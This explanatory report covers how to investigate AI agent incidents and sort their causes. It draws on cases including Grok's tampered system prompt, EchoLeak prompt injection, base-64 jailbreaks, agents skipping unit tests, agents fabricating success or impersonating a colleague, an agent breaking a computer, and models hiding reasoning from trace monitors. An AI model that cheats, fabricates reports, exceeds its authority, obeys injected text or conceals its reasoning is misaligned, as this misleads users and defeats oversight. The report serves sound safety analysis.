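Developers write system prompts in ordinary language and can change them in minutes without retraining the model. A change applies to every conversation in the product that uses the prompt. In September 2024, for example, Anthropic added an instruction about news to the system prompt of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a user mentioned events from after its training data ended, Claude was to explain this limit and not call the events rumours. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Claude's earlier answers may have confused people who didn't know why it seemed unaware of the news.

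A short-lived change can also do widespread damage. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. One began when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

xAI said that someone had altered the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, without authorisation, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI reversed the change and promised additional checks. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

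An investigator can easily test whether a system prompt caused an incident. Because the model's answers vary, the investigator can ask the baseball question many times with each prompt, old and new, keeping the model and everything else the same. If the political reply appears only with the new prompt, the new prompt almost certainly caused it. The same comparison for GPT-4o would have required several new training runs.

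Recording only "system prompt" as the cause would be correct, but it wouldn't explain how the faulty prompt got there. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Two such changes within about three months suggest a lasting weakness in how the company controlled access to the prompt. Ezell and colleagues' scheme has no category for that weakness, because the review process is part of the company, not the agent.

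### Scaffolding

Programmers write scaffolding like other software, and in it they decide what reaches the model, in what form, and which of the model's requests the agent carries out. A mistake in this code can affect every use that depends on it. For example, the scaffolding of an agent repairing a program might pass on only the last hundred lines of each test's output. If the error messages appear earlier, the model never receives them and may not fix the bug. Scaffolding can also fail as a safeguard, for instance when a scanner that checks tools for malicious instructions misses some.

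These suspicions are often the easiest to test, because ordinary code usually gives the same result for the same input. The investigator can run the recorded test output through the scaffolding again and check whether the error messages are still there afterwards. If they aren't, the scaffolding removed them. The investigator should then restore the messages and rerun the agent, since the model might have overlooked them even if it had received them.

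### Task definition

The task itself can be hard to carry out properly, even for an agent with no design flaw. The request may be unclear. For example, asking for a "concise" summary is less clear than asking for three sentences, because people will disagree about what counts as concise. The agent may also have too little time, money or computing power. More computing power often improves results because the agent can reason for longer or make several attempts.

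Instructions may also conflict. For example, a car dealership might set up an agent to sell cars, but a customer might ask it to research something unrelated, and the agent may comply.

An investigator can rewrite the request, raise the budget or remove a conflicting instruction, then run the agent again. If the agent still fails about as often, the task probably wasn't the cause.

### Tools

Tools determine what an agent can do and much of what it can find out. Ezell and colleagues identify five kinds of problem:

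- **Unavailable tools.** A customer service agent normally bases its advice on a customer's past orders. When it has made too many requests to the order system, the system turns it away, and the agent gives generic advice instead.
- **Excessive access.** The agent has more tools or permissions than the task requires, which increases the damage that a mistake or an attacker can do.
- **Faulty tools.** A coding environment may contain outdated or incompatible software.
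- **Opaque tools.** The agent can't see everything that a tool does, such as the full record of a program it has run, and so may not notice an error.
- **Insecure tools.** Agents read a description of each tool to learn how to use it. An attacker can hide an instruction in that description, for example to send the user's data to a stranger.

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described an agent that could log in to its user's computer over SSH and run commands. The agent made changes the user had not intended and left the computer unusable. Ezell and colleagues cite the case as evidence that tools can play a large part in incidents.

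The access made the damage possible but doesn't fully explain it, because an agent with the same access could have left the system alone. The user might not have specified in the request what the agent should leave untouched, which would be another contextual factor. If the scaffolding ran risky commands without the user's approval, that would be a system factor. To compare these explanations, an investigator could recreate the computer's original state in a virtual machine and rerun the agent many times, changing one condition at a time.

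Removing the agent's permission to alter system files would probably prevent the damage in every run. That would make it a good remedy, but it would reveal little about why the agent made the changes, because it would work equally well whether the agent had misunderstood the request or planned recklessly.

### Information and prompt injection

The information an agent needs may be missing, poor or hostile. It is missing when, for instance, an article is behind a paywall, and poor when a web page contains false claims or a tool's instructions are incomplete. In both cases the investigator can supply the correct information and see whether the agent then succeeds.

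Hostile information is harder to deal with, and its main form is prompt injection. Many conventional programs can keep instructions separate from data. A well-designed database, for example, receives its command first and then treats whatever a customer types into a form as a name or address, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such separation, because it computes its output from everything it receives as one sequence of text. The scaffolding can label where each part came from, but the labels are part of the same input. The model has to learn in training to treat the labelled parts differently, and nothing guarantees that it always will.

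An agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds in a document, such as when a user asks it to install a program by following an online guide. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by training the agent to ignore all such instructions. The agent has to distinguish instructions that serve the user's request from those that don't, and an attacker can disguise the second kind as the first.

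One partial defence is an "instruction hierarchy", which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model is trained to prioritise the system prompt over the user's request, and both over text from tools. This is a learned tendency, so it can fail, and attackers can keep trying new wordings. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

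An attack usually succeeds only if hostile text reaches the agent, the model follows it, and the agent has a tool that can do the harm. An investigator can confirm that the text triggered the incident by removing it and running the agent again. This test won't show which of the other two conditions would have been easier to change, so the investigator should also rerun the attack with stricter screening and with fewer permissions.

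### The boundary between system and context

A reward function can seem to be both a system factor and a contextual factor. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The score was supposed to encourage the agent to race, but it learned to collect more points by going round in circles. The reward function was a design choice, and it was also the agent's only description of the task.

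Ezell and colleagues advise classifying a factor by its remedy, but their own definition of a system factor gives a clearer test, since it covers only what stays the same across uses. An analyst can ask whether the factor could differ between two uses of the same version of the agent. A released language model's reward function could not differ, because training had finished before anyone used the product, so it is a system factor. The boat is harder to classify only because its designers built it for a single task, so the task never varied either.

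The same test helps with several other cases:

| Factor | System factor if | Contextual factor if |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | the developer grants them in every use | a user grants them for one task |
| Missing error messages | the scaffolding always cuts long output | one particular tool hides them |
| Memory of earlier conversations | the way the agent stores and uses memories is at fault | the memories of one user are at fault |

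Ezell and colleagues give an agent that can't see all the errors in its terminal as an example of a scaffolding problem, but an agent that can't see all the logs from its code as an example of a tool problem. Two analysts could follow the paper faithfully and still put the same missing error messages in different categories, so a test for telling the two apart is useful.

Their advice does little harm when a team investigates one incident to prevent another. It works less well when the remedy changes something other than the cause. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, although it thought the flattery came from training. An analyst who classified the cause by the available remedy would have recorded it as the system prompt on Sunday and changed it to training on Monday.

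The advice also makes the category depend on who is investigating. A user can restrict an agent's access but can't retrain the model, while the developer can do both, so they might classify the same incident differently. Counts of system and contextual factors in a database would then partly reflect how many reports came from users and how many from developers.

Investigators could avoid this by recording causes and remedies separately. In the case of the unusable computer, they would record the broad access as a contextual factor if the user had granted it for that task. They could then list remedies for both the user, who can set narrower permissions, and the developer, who can add an approval step before risky commands.

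## Cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a breakdown in an agent's functioning that makes it fail at the intended task. This includes doing the task badly and doing something nobody wanted. Only flaws in output or behaviour count, so when an investigator writes that an agent misunderstood a request, they mean that its actions were consistent with a wrong reading of the request.

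The scheme groups these errors under four functions from IDHEAS: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. An agent goes through these functions in order and repeats the cycle, because most tasks consist of many smaller tasks.

### The four functions in one task

Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to add card payments to a website through Stripe, a payment processor.

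Observation fails when the agent doesn't detect an input or gives it too little attention. For example, the website may already have a payment endpoint, an address where it receives payment requests. An agent that overlooks it will plan to build a second one. Ezell and colleagues list four forms of the error: expecting the wrong information, failing to notice something relevant, concentrating on something irrelevant, and having too little memory for all the relevant material. The last might happen if the website's code is longer than the model can take in at once.

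Understanding fails when the agent doesn't identify what an input means for the task. The agent might read that the site sells subscriptions without realising that it has to write code to bill customers automatically. It may have misinterpreted what it read, or drawn a conclusion from too little information, a wrong assumption or misleading information, such as an outdated code comment saying that another program handles renewals.

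Decision-making fails when the agent doesn't properly consider, evaluate and choose between courses of action. In the example, it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe supplies ready-made components that carry less security risk. This function has the most sub-types:

- misinterpreting what the user or developer wants
- choosing the wrong goal, or ranking goals wrongly, for example by putting the user's request above the system prompt
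- forgetting the goal or getting distracted from it
- considering a plan that can't work, such as one that needs a tool the agent can't use
- considering too few alternatives
- judging the options by the wrong criteria, such as a mistaken idea of what is legal

The home-made card form could be an example of either of the last two. The agent may never have considered Stripe's components, or it may have considered them and given security too little weight.

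Action execution fails when the agent carries out its plan badly. It might write the payment code but leave out error handling, so a declined card crashes the page. The sub-types are failing to act, acting incorrectly (for example, by sending a badly structured request to another program) and failing to monitor the result, as when an agent doesn't respond to an error message from a tool.

Some of these sub-types overlap. A user's request is information, so misreading it seems like an error of understanding, but Ezell and colleagues list misinterpreted intentions under decision-making. An agent that doesn't respond to an error message may have noticed it and failed to act, or may not have noticed it at all. To get comparable results, analysts would need a rule for these cases, such as recording the earliest function that failed.

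### One result, several possible errors

Suppose the finished website charges subscribers only for the first month. A failure of any of the four functions could cause this.

| Function | What the agent might have done |
|---|---|
| Observation | Overlooked the file that describes the monthly plans |
| Understanding | Read the file but treated each plan as a single purchase |
| Decision-making | Saw that the charges had to recur, but chose to trigger them with a timer that stops when the server restarts |
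| Action execution | Chose Stripe's recurring billing but mistyped the setting that turns it on |

Testing a renewal before launch would reveal the problem in every case, but it wouldn't stop the agent from making the same error on its next job. To prevent that, the developer would have to know which error the agent made. Better file search, for instance, might keep the agent from overlooking a file, but it wouldn't keep it from mistyping a setting.

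In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. They had the language model Claude read each run in full and trace the failure to the first error. In 44 runs, an agent had checked some work and wrongly approved it. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs and a fabricated claim in another 16. In six, one agent had garbled the task when handing it to others. An agent had misread or dropped an observation in four, and the original instructions were defective in two. The label "incorrect verification" fits all 44, but an engineer can't tell from it what the checker should have looked at.

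The visible symptom can also appear long after the error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) analysed 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The typical run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error around step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without any message. The agent carried on as if the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. It saw an error only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. An investigator who started from that later error might record a failure of action execution, but the decisive error was one of understanding, because the agent had treated the absence of a message as proof of success.

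Conversely, failures that look unrelated may involve the same function. Some AI systems comply with malicious requests they would normally refuse if the user writes them in base-64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding, because the system doesn't recognise the encoded text as a malicious request. They see a similar pattern in models that can do a task in English but not in another language. In both cases, the model responds differently to inputs that mean the same thing. But a model that gives a useful answer to a base-64 request must have decoded it, so one could also say that it understood the words and made a bad decision about whether to comply.

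### Where failed runs go wrong

Several research teams have counted where agents fail, and their results differ sharply.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failures from the code-sharing site GitHub and 397 from research papers. The GitHub failures came from 467 fault reports and proposed code changes in 229 projects, none later than August 2025. A language model split each report into single faults, and people checked the splits. A human annotator then labelled each failure by the stage of work and the capability involved, with a second language model helping to review the labels. Another person independently relabelled a sample, and agreement with the first labels was well above the level expected by chance.

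In the GitHub reports, 65.5 per cent of failures concerned "actuation", or carrying out actions such as running code or calling a tool, and 10.8 per cent concerned reasoning. In the research papers, the shares were 17.4 per cent for actuation and 27.7 per cent for reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that neither set shows how common each failure is in practice. When a tool crashes, a programmer can paste the error message into a report, but a poor plan may not leave such obvious evidence.

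In the largest group of GitHub failures, 771 arose from actions during the main working stage. In 61 per cent of these, the fault lay outside the agent, often in an external service that had changed or stopped working. Ezell and colleagues would call that a contextual factor. Only about 300 failures in the group, a quarter of all the GitHub failures, were the agent's own, so the GitHub figure does not show that most agents fail at action execution.

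Li and colleagues also looked for repairs in 50 of these 771 cases and found 17. Ten of the repaired faults lay outside the agent, and developers had fixed all of them outside it. The other seven were in the agent's behaviour, and developers had fixed four in the agent and three by changing the configuration, the surrounding framework or the documentation. The sample is very small, but it is some evidence that separating the agent's errors from its circumstances helps to locate the remedy.

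In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long professional tasks contributed by specialists, such as extracting figures from a company's annual report or laying out a circuit board. They classified the failures of one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 4.7. The agent fully passed about 13 per cent of the 152 public tasks, leaving roughly 130 failures. One AI system read the records of each failed run and wrote an analysis citing the evidence, and another sorted the analyses into categories. Sun and colleagues report no human check of the labels, and they excluded runs that ran out of time or computing resources.

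The largest category was a poor approach (47 per cent), in which the agent chose the wrong strategy (30 per cent) or stopped before finishing (17 per cent). Failures of understanding, mostly gaps in specialist knowledge, made up 31 per cent, and failures of execution 22 per cent. Sun and colleagues combine the first two categories and conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge. Their definitions don't support this, because they used "approach" for cases in which the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan. Gaps in knowledge account for only 25 per cent, and even that may be too high, because the classifying model was instructed to choose this label if an expert would have avoided the mistake. An expert would also avoid many mistakes that have nothing to do with knowledge.

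Zhao and colleagues have the most thoroughly checked labels. They ran seven models with three kinds of scaffolding on the same 89 command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, then two people reviewed every failed run and settled each label. In 57.9 per cent of failures, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misinterpreted information that was available to it. The most common single cause, at 30.7 per cent, was acting on an unverified assumption. For example, one agent tried to create a folder using sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, and received the message "sudo: not found". The program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and put the folder in the wrong place.

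The table matches the labels from these studies to the four functions. The matches are interpretations, since none of the studies used Ezell and colleagues' scheme. For Li and colleagues, the table gives only the GitHub figures.

| | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Part of perception | No separate label | Neglected requirement 14.9%; ignored signal 4.1% | Part of misread or dropped observation (11% in all) |
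| Understanding | Part of perception | No clear match | False premise 30.7%; misread output 4.4% | Part of misread or dropped observation |
| Decision-making | Reasoning 10.8% | Wrong strategy 30%; stopped early 17% | Premature action 3.7% | Wrong decision 42% |
| Action execution | The agent's share of actuation; self-regulation 11.6% | Wrong output format 10%; bugs 8%; trouble with graphical software 4% | Sound strategy, poor execution 8.8% | No separate label |
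| No clear place | Learning 4.1%; faults outside the agent | Knowledge gap 25%; fabrication 6% | Knowledge gap 24.0%; outside obstacle 8.8%; other 0.6% | Fabrication 26%; coordination 8%; faults in tools, instructions or surroundings 12% |

The last row contains several different problems. Outside obstacles are contextual factors, so the scheme is correct to leave them out of the cognitive errors. A knowledge gap usually comes from training, which makes it a system factor, but it can show up as an error in any of the four functions. The scheme has no category for coordination because it dropped teamwork, which would affect about one in twelve of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied.

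Fabrication is the most serious omission from Ezell and colleagues' list of sub-types. Agents in Wang and colleagues' sample asserted facts they had never looked up, or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. The nearest sub-type in the list is drawing a conclusion from insufficient information, which poorly describes an agent that reports a test it never ran. Sun and colleagues classify fabrication as an error of understanding, but a false report of a test seems closer to a bad decision.

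The exact share of each error depends heavily on the tasks and the labels. Wrong decisions are the most common error in two of the studies and false beliefs in a third, partly because a false belief leads to a wrong decision and an analyst can record either. Labels within a single study can be just as hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues label the sudo case a false premise, but their label for misreading an error message would fit equally well. Both labels fall under the broader function of understanding, so analysts who disagreed about the label would still agree on the function.

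Sun et al. and Zhao et al. both have a label for carrying out a sound plan badly. It covers 22 per cent of failures in the first study and 8.8 per cent in the second. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, so these proportions may have changed.

### Whether the vocabulary treats software as a mind

The names of the four functions come from human psychology, and some researchers object to applying such words to software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that terms like "reasoning" and "hallucination" are convenient but can encourage unfounded assumptions about a system's mentality. In psychology, for instance, hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there. When a language model invents a court case, it produces false text, but this isn't evidence that it perceived anything.

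The wrong word could also mislead an investigation. Suppose the scaffolding cut an agent's instructions from the model's input to save space. If investigators write that the agent "forgot" its instructions, the developer might try to remind it, as they would a person, instead of fixing the code.

Ezell and colleagues anticipate the objection, saying that their categories suggest hypotheses about an agent's behaviour "without implying a human-like mental state" and that the four functions may not match its workings perfectly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) supports this approach. It recommends describing what a system can reliably do instead of asking whether it has a mind. This avoids both treating a fluent model as a person and dismissing abilities it demonstrably has.

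The reply works when an investigator can restate the error as a mismatch between input and output, without assuming that the agent has a mind. For example, "The agent didn't understand the subscriptions" can be restated as "the file described monthly plans, and the agent's code charges once".

The classification works less well for separating errors of observation from errors of understanding. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 19 of those 68, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. In another 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. The evidence had no visible effect in those runs, but the record doesn't show whether the agents noticed it. A person who ignores a warning can sometimes explain whether they saw it. An agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because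 its reasoning trace may not match the process that produced its action.

An experiment could help distinguish errors of observation from errors of understanding or decision-making. The investigator could move the ignored evidence to the top of the input and run the agent many times. If the agent now usually corrects itself, the position of the evidence mattered and "observation" is a fair label. If the error persists, a failure of understanding or decision-making becomes more likely. Where nobody can run this test, recording "observation or understanding" would be more accurate than choosing one. New terms probably wouldn't help much, since the proposed replacements for "hallucination" also rely on metaphors.

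### Errors and violations

The other objection concerns agents that competently do the wrong thing. HFACS would class wilful rule-breaking as a violation, but Ezell and colleagues count it as a cognitive error. One of their examples is an OpenAI agent whose reasoning trace during an evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests (small automatic checks on a program). An agent that carries out such a plan has detected the tests, worked out how to get past them and acted effectively, so it seems odd to say that its cognition broke down.

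One defence of the scheme is that it measures error against the task people intended, whatever the agent was pursuing. By this standard, the cheating agent made a decision-making error because it chose the wrong goal. Investigators then don't have to prove that the agent broke a rule wilfully, which may be impossible.

Ezell and colleagues' scheme lets an investigator classify an agent's bad decision without settling whether the agent disregarded a limit or never took it into account. This helps with a run that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account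 went beyond anything the task authorised, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent disregarded a limit or never took the limit into account.

This justifies leaving out the word "wilful", but it doesn't justify counting skilful misconduct and simple mistakes together. A more capable agent should overlook fewer files, but it may also be better at cheating. If a database counted both as cognitive errors, the total could fall while misconduct, the more dangerous kind, became more common.

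Both kinds can also occur in the same run. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26 per cent of failed runs, using fake evidence to claim results or completed work. In 84 per cent of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. A typical such run contains an early mistake, such as a false assumption, and a later false report. An investigator who recorded only the decisive error would miss the false report that would lead a user to trust the work.

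Investigators could keep the four functions and separately record whether the agent's action conflicted with an instruction or limit in its input. They can often determine this from the activity log without making any claim about intent. They could also rerun the task many times to apply the HFACS distinction between routine and exceptional violations. If the agent skips the tests in most runs, its behaviour resembles a routine violation. In aviation, investigators respond to a routine violation by looking for whoever tolerates it. For an agent, that could be the developer whose training process rewarded programs that had never passed their tests.

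## The evidence needed to assign a cause

An investigator can suspect any of these causes but needs records to confirm one. Most of these records belong to the company that developed the agent or the one that runs it. Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that these companies should keep: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

### The three kinds of evidence

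An activity log records all of an agent's inputs and outputs. For the model, this includes the prompts, any web pages or emails it read, its reasoning trace and its actions. Ezell and colleagues also want a log for each part of the scaffolding, such as the filters and the code that turns the model's text into requests to tools. Separate logs help an investigator find where a problem began. If a filter received an email with a hidden instruction and let it through, the instruction will appear in both the input and the output in the filter's log.

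System documentation describes how developers built the agent and what they have changed since. It covers training data and methods, the parts of the scaffolding, test results and safeguards. Investigators also need access to the version of the agent involved in the incident, mainly so that they can re-run the incident. In severe cases, they may also need to examine the agent's code or the model's internals.

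Tool information covers what each tool is, what it lets the agent do and what state it was in at the time, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The activity log may omit some of this. A browser agent's log, for example, may consist of screenshots, which won't show whether someone accepted a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session. Sometimes only the user knows which accounts and permissions the agent had, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for diagnostic information, as many software companies do.

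The table condenses their list of which evidence helps to identify which causes.

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and scaffolding logs | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts and outside information | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning traces, responses, actions and timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation, change logs and scaffolding code | Yes | No | No |
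| Exact settings and access to the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | No | Yes | No |

The last column seems too strict, because a cognitive error shows up as a mismatch between what the agent received and what it did. An investigator can't show that an agent overlooked a file or ignored a tool's error message without evidence that the file or message reached the agent. User prompts, outside information and tool records therefore help to establish cognitive errors too.

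The list omits organisational records. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve their approval procedures, lists of assumed risks and documented safeguards, because these can show whether a decision or a gap in procedure contributed to an incident. In the Grok case, a log would contain the altered system prompt, and a change log would give the time of the change. An investigator would need xAI's approval records to find out how someone got round the review process.

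### What to report and what to keep

Activity logs contain personal information, and much system documentation is commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that incident reports include only part of the evidence, and that developers and the companies that deploy their agents keep the rest and give it to investigators on request.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
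| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing private | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact version, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training details, test results, safeguards and change logs; secure access in severe cases |
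| Tool information | The tool's name and version, what it can do, its instructions, and what it collects about users | What the agent did or tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and any errors |

The settings include the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, and the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices. An investigator who re-runs the incident without them may get a different result and not know why.

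Someone also has to connect the report to the right log. OpenAI's feedback form, for instance, can include a conversation identifier, which the company uses to find the records. Companies need these links because they don't detect every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

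### What the public record on EchoLeak can support

Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, the weakness that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. They had only public information, which supports some conclusion about each category of cause but is not enough to settle any of them.

The system factor is that Copilot's scaffolding neither screened out the malicious email nor stopped confidential information from reaching an outsider. An analyst can infer this from the attack's success, without knowing how Microsoft designed the scaffolding. But they can't tell from this whether Microsoft had filters that missed this email or had no suitable filters. They could probably find out from the scaffolding logs, because a filter that ran would have recorded what it received and passed on.

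The contextual factor is the best established. An attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. But there is little public information about which emails would work. A log containing the successful email would provide one example. Investigators would need access to the version of Copilot from before the repair so they could test how much the wording mattered by trying variations.

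The cognitive error is the least certain, because Copilot may have either misunderstood the hidden commands or knowingly obeyed them. A reasoning trace could help show which happened. If the model had written that the email looked like an attack and then obeyed it, the flaw would be in decision-making. If it had treated the commands as part of the user's request, "understanding" would be the better label. A trace that didn't mention the commands wouldn't settle the question.

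Microsoft's records of the repair would show how much risk remains. If the company only closed the route by which the data left, Copilot might still follow hidden commands, and another attacker might find a different route for the data. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the repair.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can contain the most direct evidence of why an agent acted, such as the OpenAI agent's plan to skip unit tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers monitor traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that traces may become less informative.

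A trace can mislead an investigator in two main ways. The model may leave out the reasoning that determined its action, or it may write an explanation that doesn't match the process behind the action.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes tests in which leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning traces. This offers some reassurance about false explanations, because a model that can't control its trace should find it hard to deliberately give a false explanation there.

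By November OpenAI was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text more accurately after initial training were better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In December, draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence that better text prediction goes with better unwritten reasoning, and urged all the leading developers to publish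 figures on the relationship.

These trends make it riskier to treat a clean trace as evidence of innocence. Suppose an investigator thinks that an agent is equally likely to have cheated or made an honest mistake, and that an agent making an honest mistake never writes about cheating. The numbers here are invented:

- If cheating agents reveal their plan 80 per cent of the time, a clean trace lowers the probability of cheating from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17).
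- If they reveal it only 20 per cent of the time, a clean trace lowers the probability to just 44 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44).

A trace that does contain a plan to cheat would be strong evidence in both cases.

### Training that spoils traces

Developers can make traces less informative by training on them. If a grader reads the trace and penalises a plan to cheat, a model can improve its score by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In an experiment that Ezell and colleagues cite, Baker and colleagues found that strong pressure of this kind can lead models to hide undesirable behaviour.

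OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally let graders, which were themselves language models, read the traces of the models they were scoring. It discovered this by scanning earlier training runs with an automatic system it had built to detect such exposure. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the model's attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the traces had probably not degraded much. Access to the traces made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of how informative the traces were stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that this measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

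The AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw an early draft of the disclosure and assessed the evidence. Its assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. Graders that never saw a trace might disagree about 3 per cent of the time only because their instructions were worded differently, so the tests could miss a grader that changed its score because of the trace 1 per cent of the time.

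Such a small effect could still matter because the training is so extensive. If it involved ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), as the review supposes it might have, one per cent of the affected 1.5 per cent would be 1.5 billion tokens. The author puts the chance that the models learned to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying, at about 3 per cent. Even then, their traces would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. If this is right, an investigator could trust a trace more as evidence of what an agent planned than of any wider goal behind the plan.

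Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed the reasoning traces of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and this was at least its second such incident.

Hiding reasoning traces from graders may not be enough to keep the traces informative. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on uninformative traces. Rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it writes its reasoning. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental trace grading at OpenAI.

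Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards traces for helping to predict the model's output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful through shortening, training against a monitor or training on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three. However, a trace can help predict an action without fully explaining what caused it.

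An investigator who relies on a trace should therefore find out how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues want change logs to cover feedback and learning methods. The logs should also state whether any grader could read the traces and whether the developer trained the model on another model's output.

### What companies must report, and when

Laws now require some companies to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main rules as of mid-2026 and found large differences in what companies must report and how fully they must explain the causes.

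The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. In its draft reporting templates, the European Commission first asks two brief questions about causes, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and lets the company leave the definitive root cause to its final report.

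The third draft of the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, from 2025, would have committed signatories to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and to supply a root cause analysis. The analysis would have covered the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them. A company can only reconstruct events from the records it has kept, so a duty like this is weak without rules on how long to keep them.

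California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its internal numbers), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
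- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Deception by a model counts as a reportable incident even if nobody comes to harm, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. To decide whether it must report a case, a developer therefore has to judge the model's behaviour as well as its effects. Reasoning traces could be important evidence, so training that makes them less informative could hide reportable incidents.

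The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. An earlier version would have applied only to much larger disasters, those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least a billion dollars in damage.

The OECD's framework is a common format for reports, not a law, but it involves more analysis from the outset. The person reporting an incident states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can also choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

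The Commission's staged approach suits the evidence better. Within two days a company can preserve its logs and identify the version of the agent, but it might have to train several new models to trace a fault like GPT-4o's flattery to one reward signal. The OECD's categories would make reports easier to compare, but people who have to choose one early may guess. As a compromise, Sidhu and colleagues propose staged reports in which each answer is labelled "known", "estimated" or "unknown". This would also help the editors of public databases. Paeth and colleagues found that uncertainty is unavoidable in incident reporting, and they looked for ways to record incidents whose causes are in doubt.

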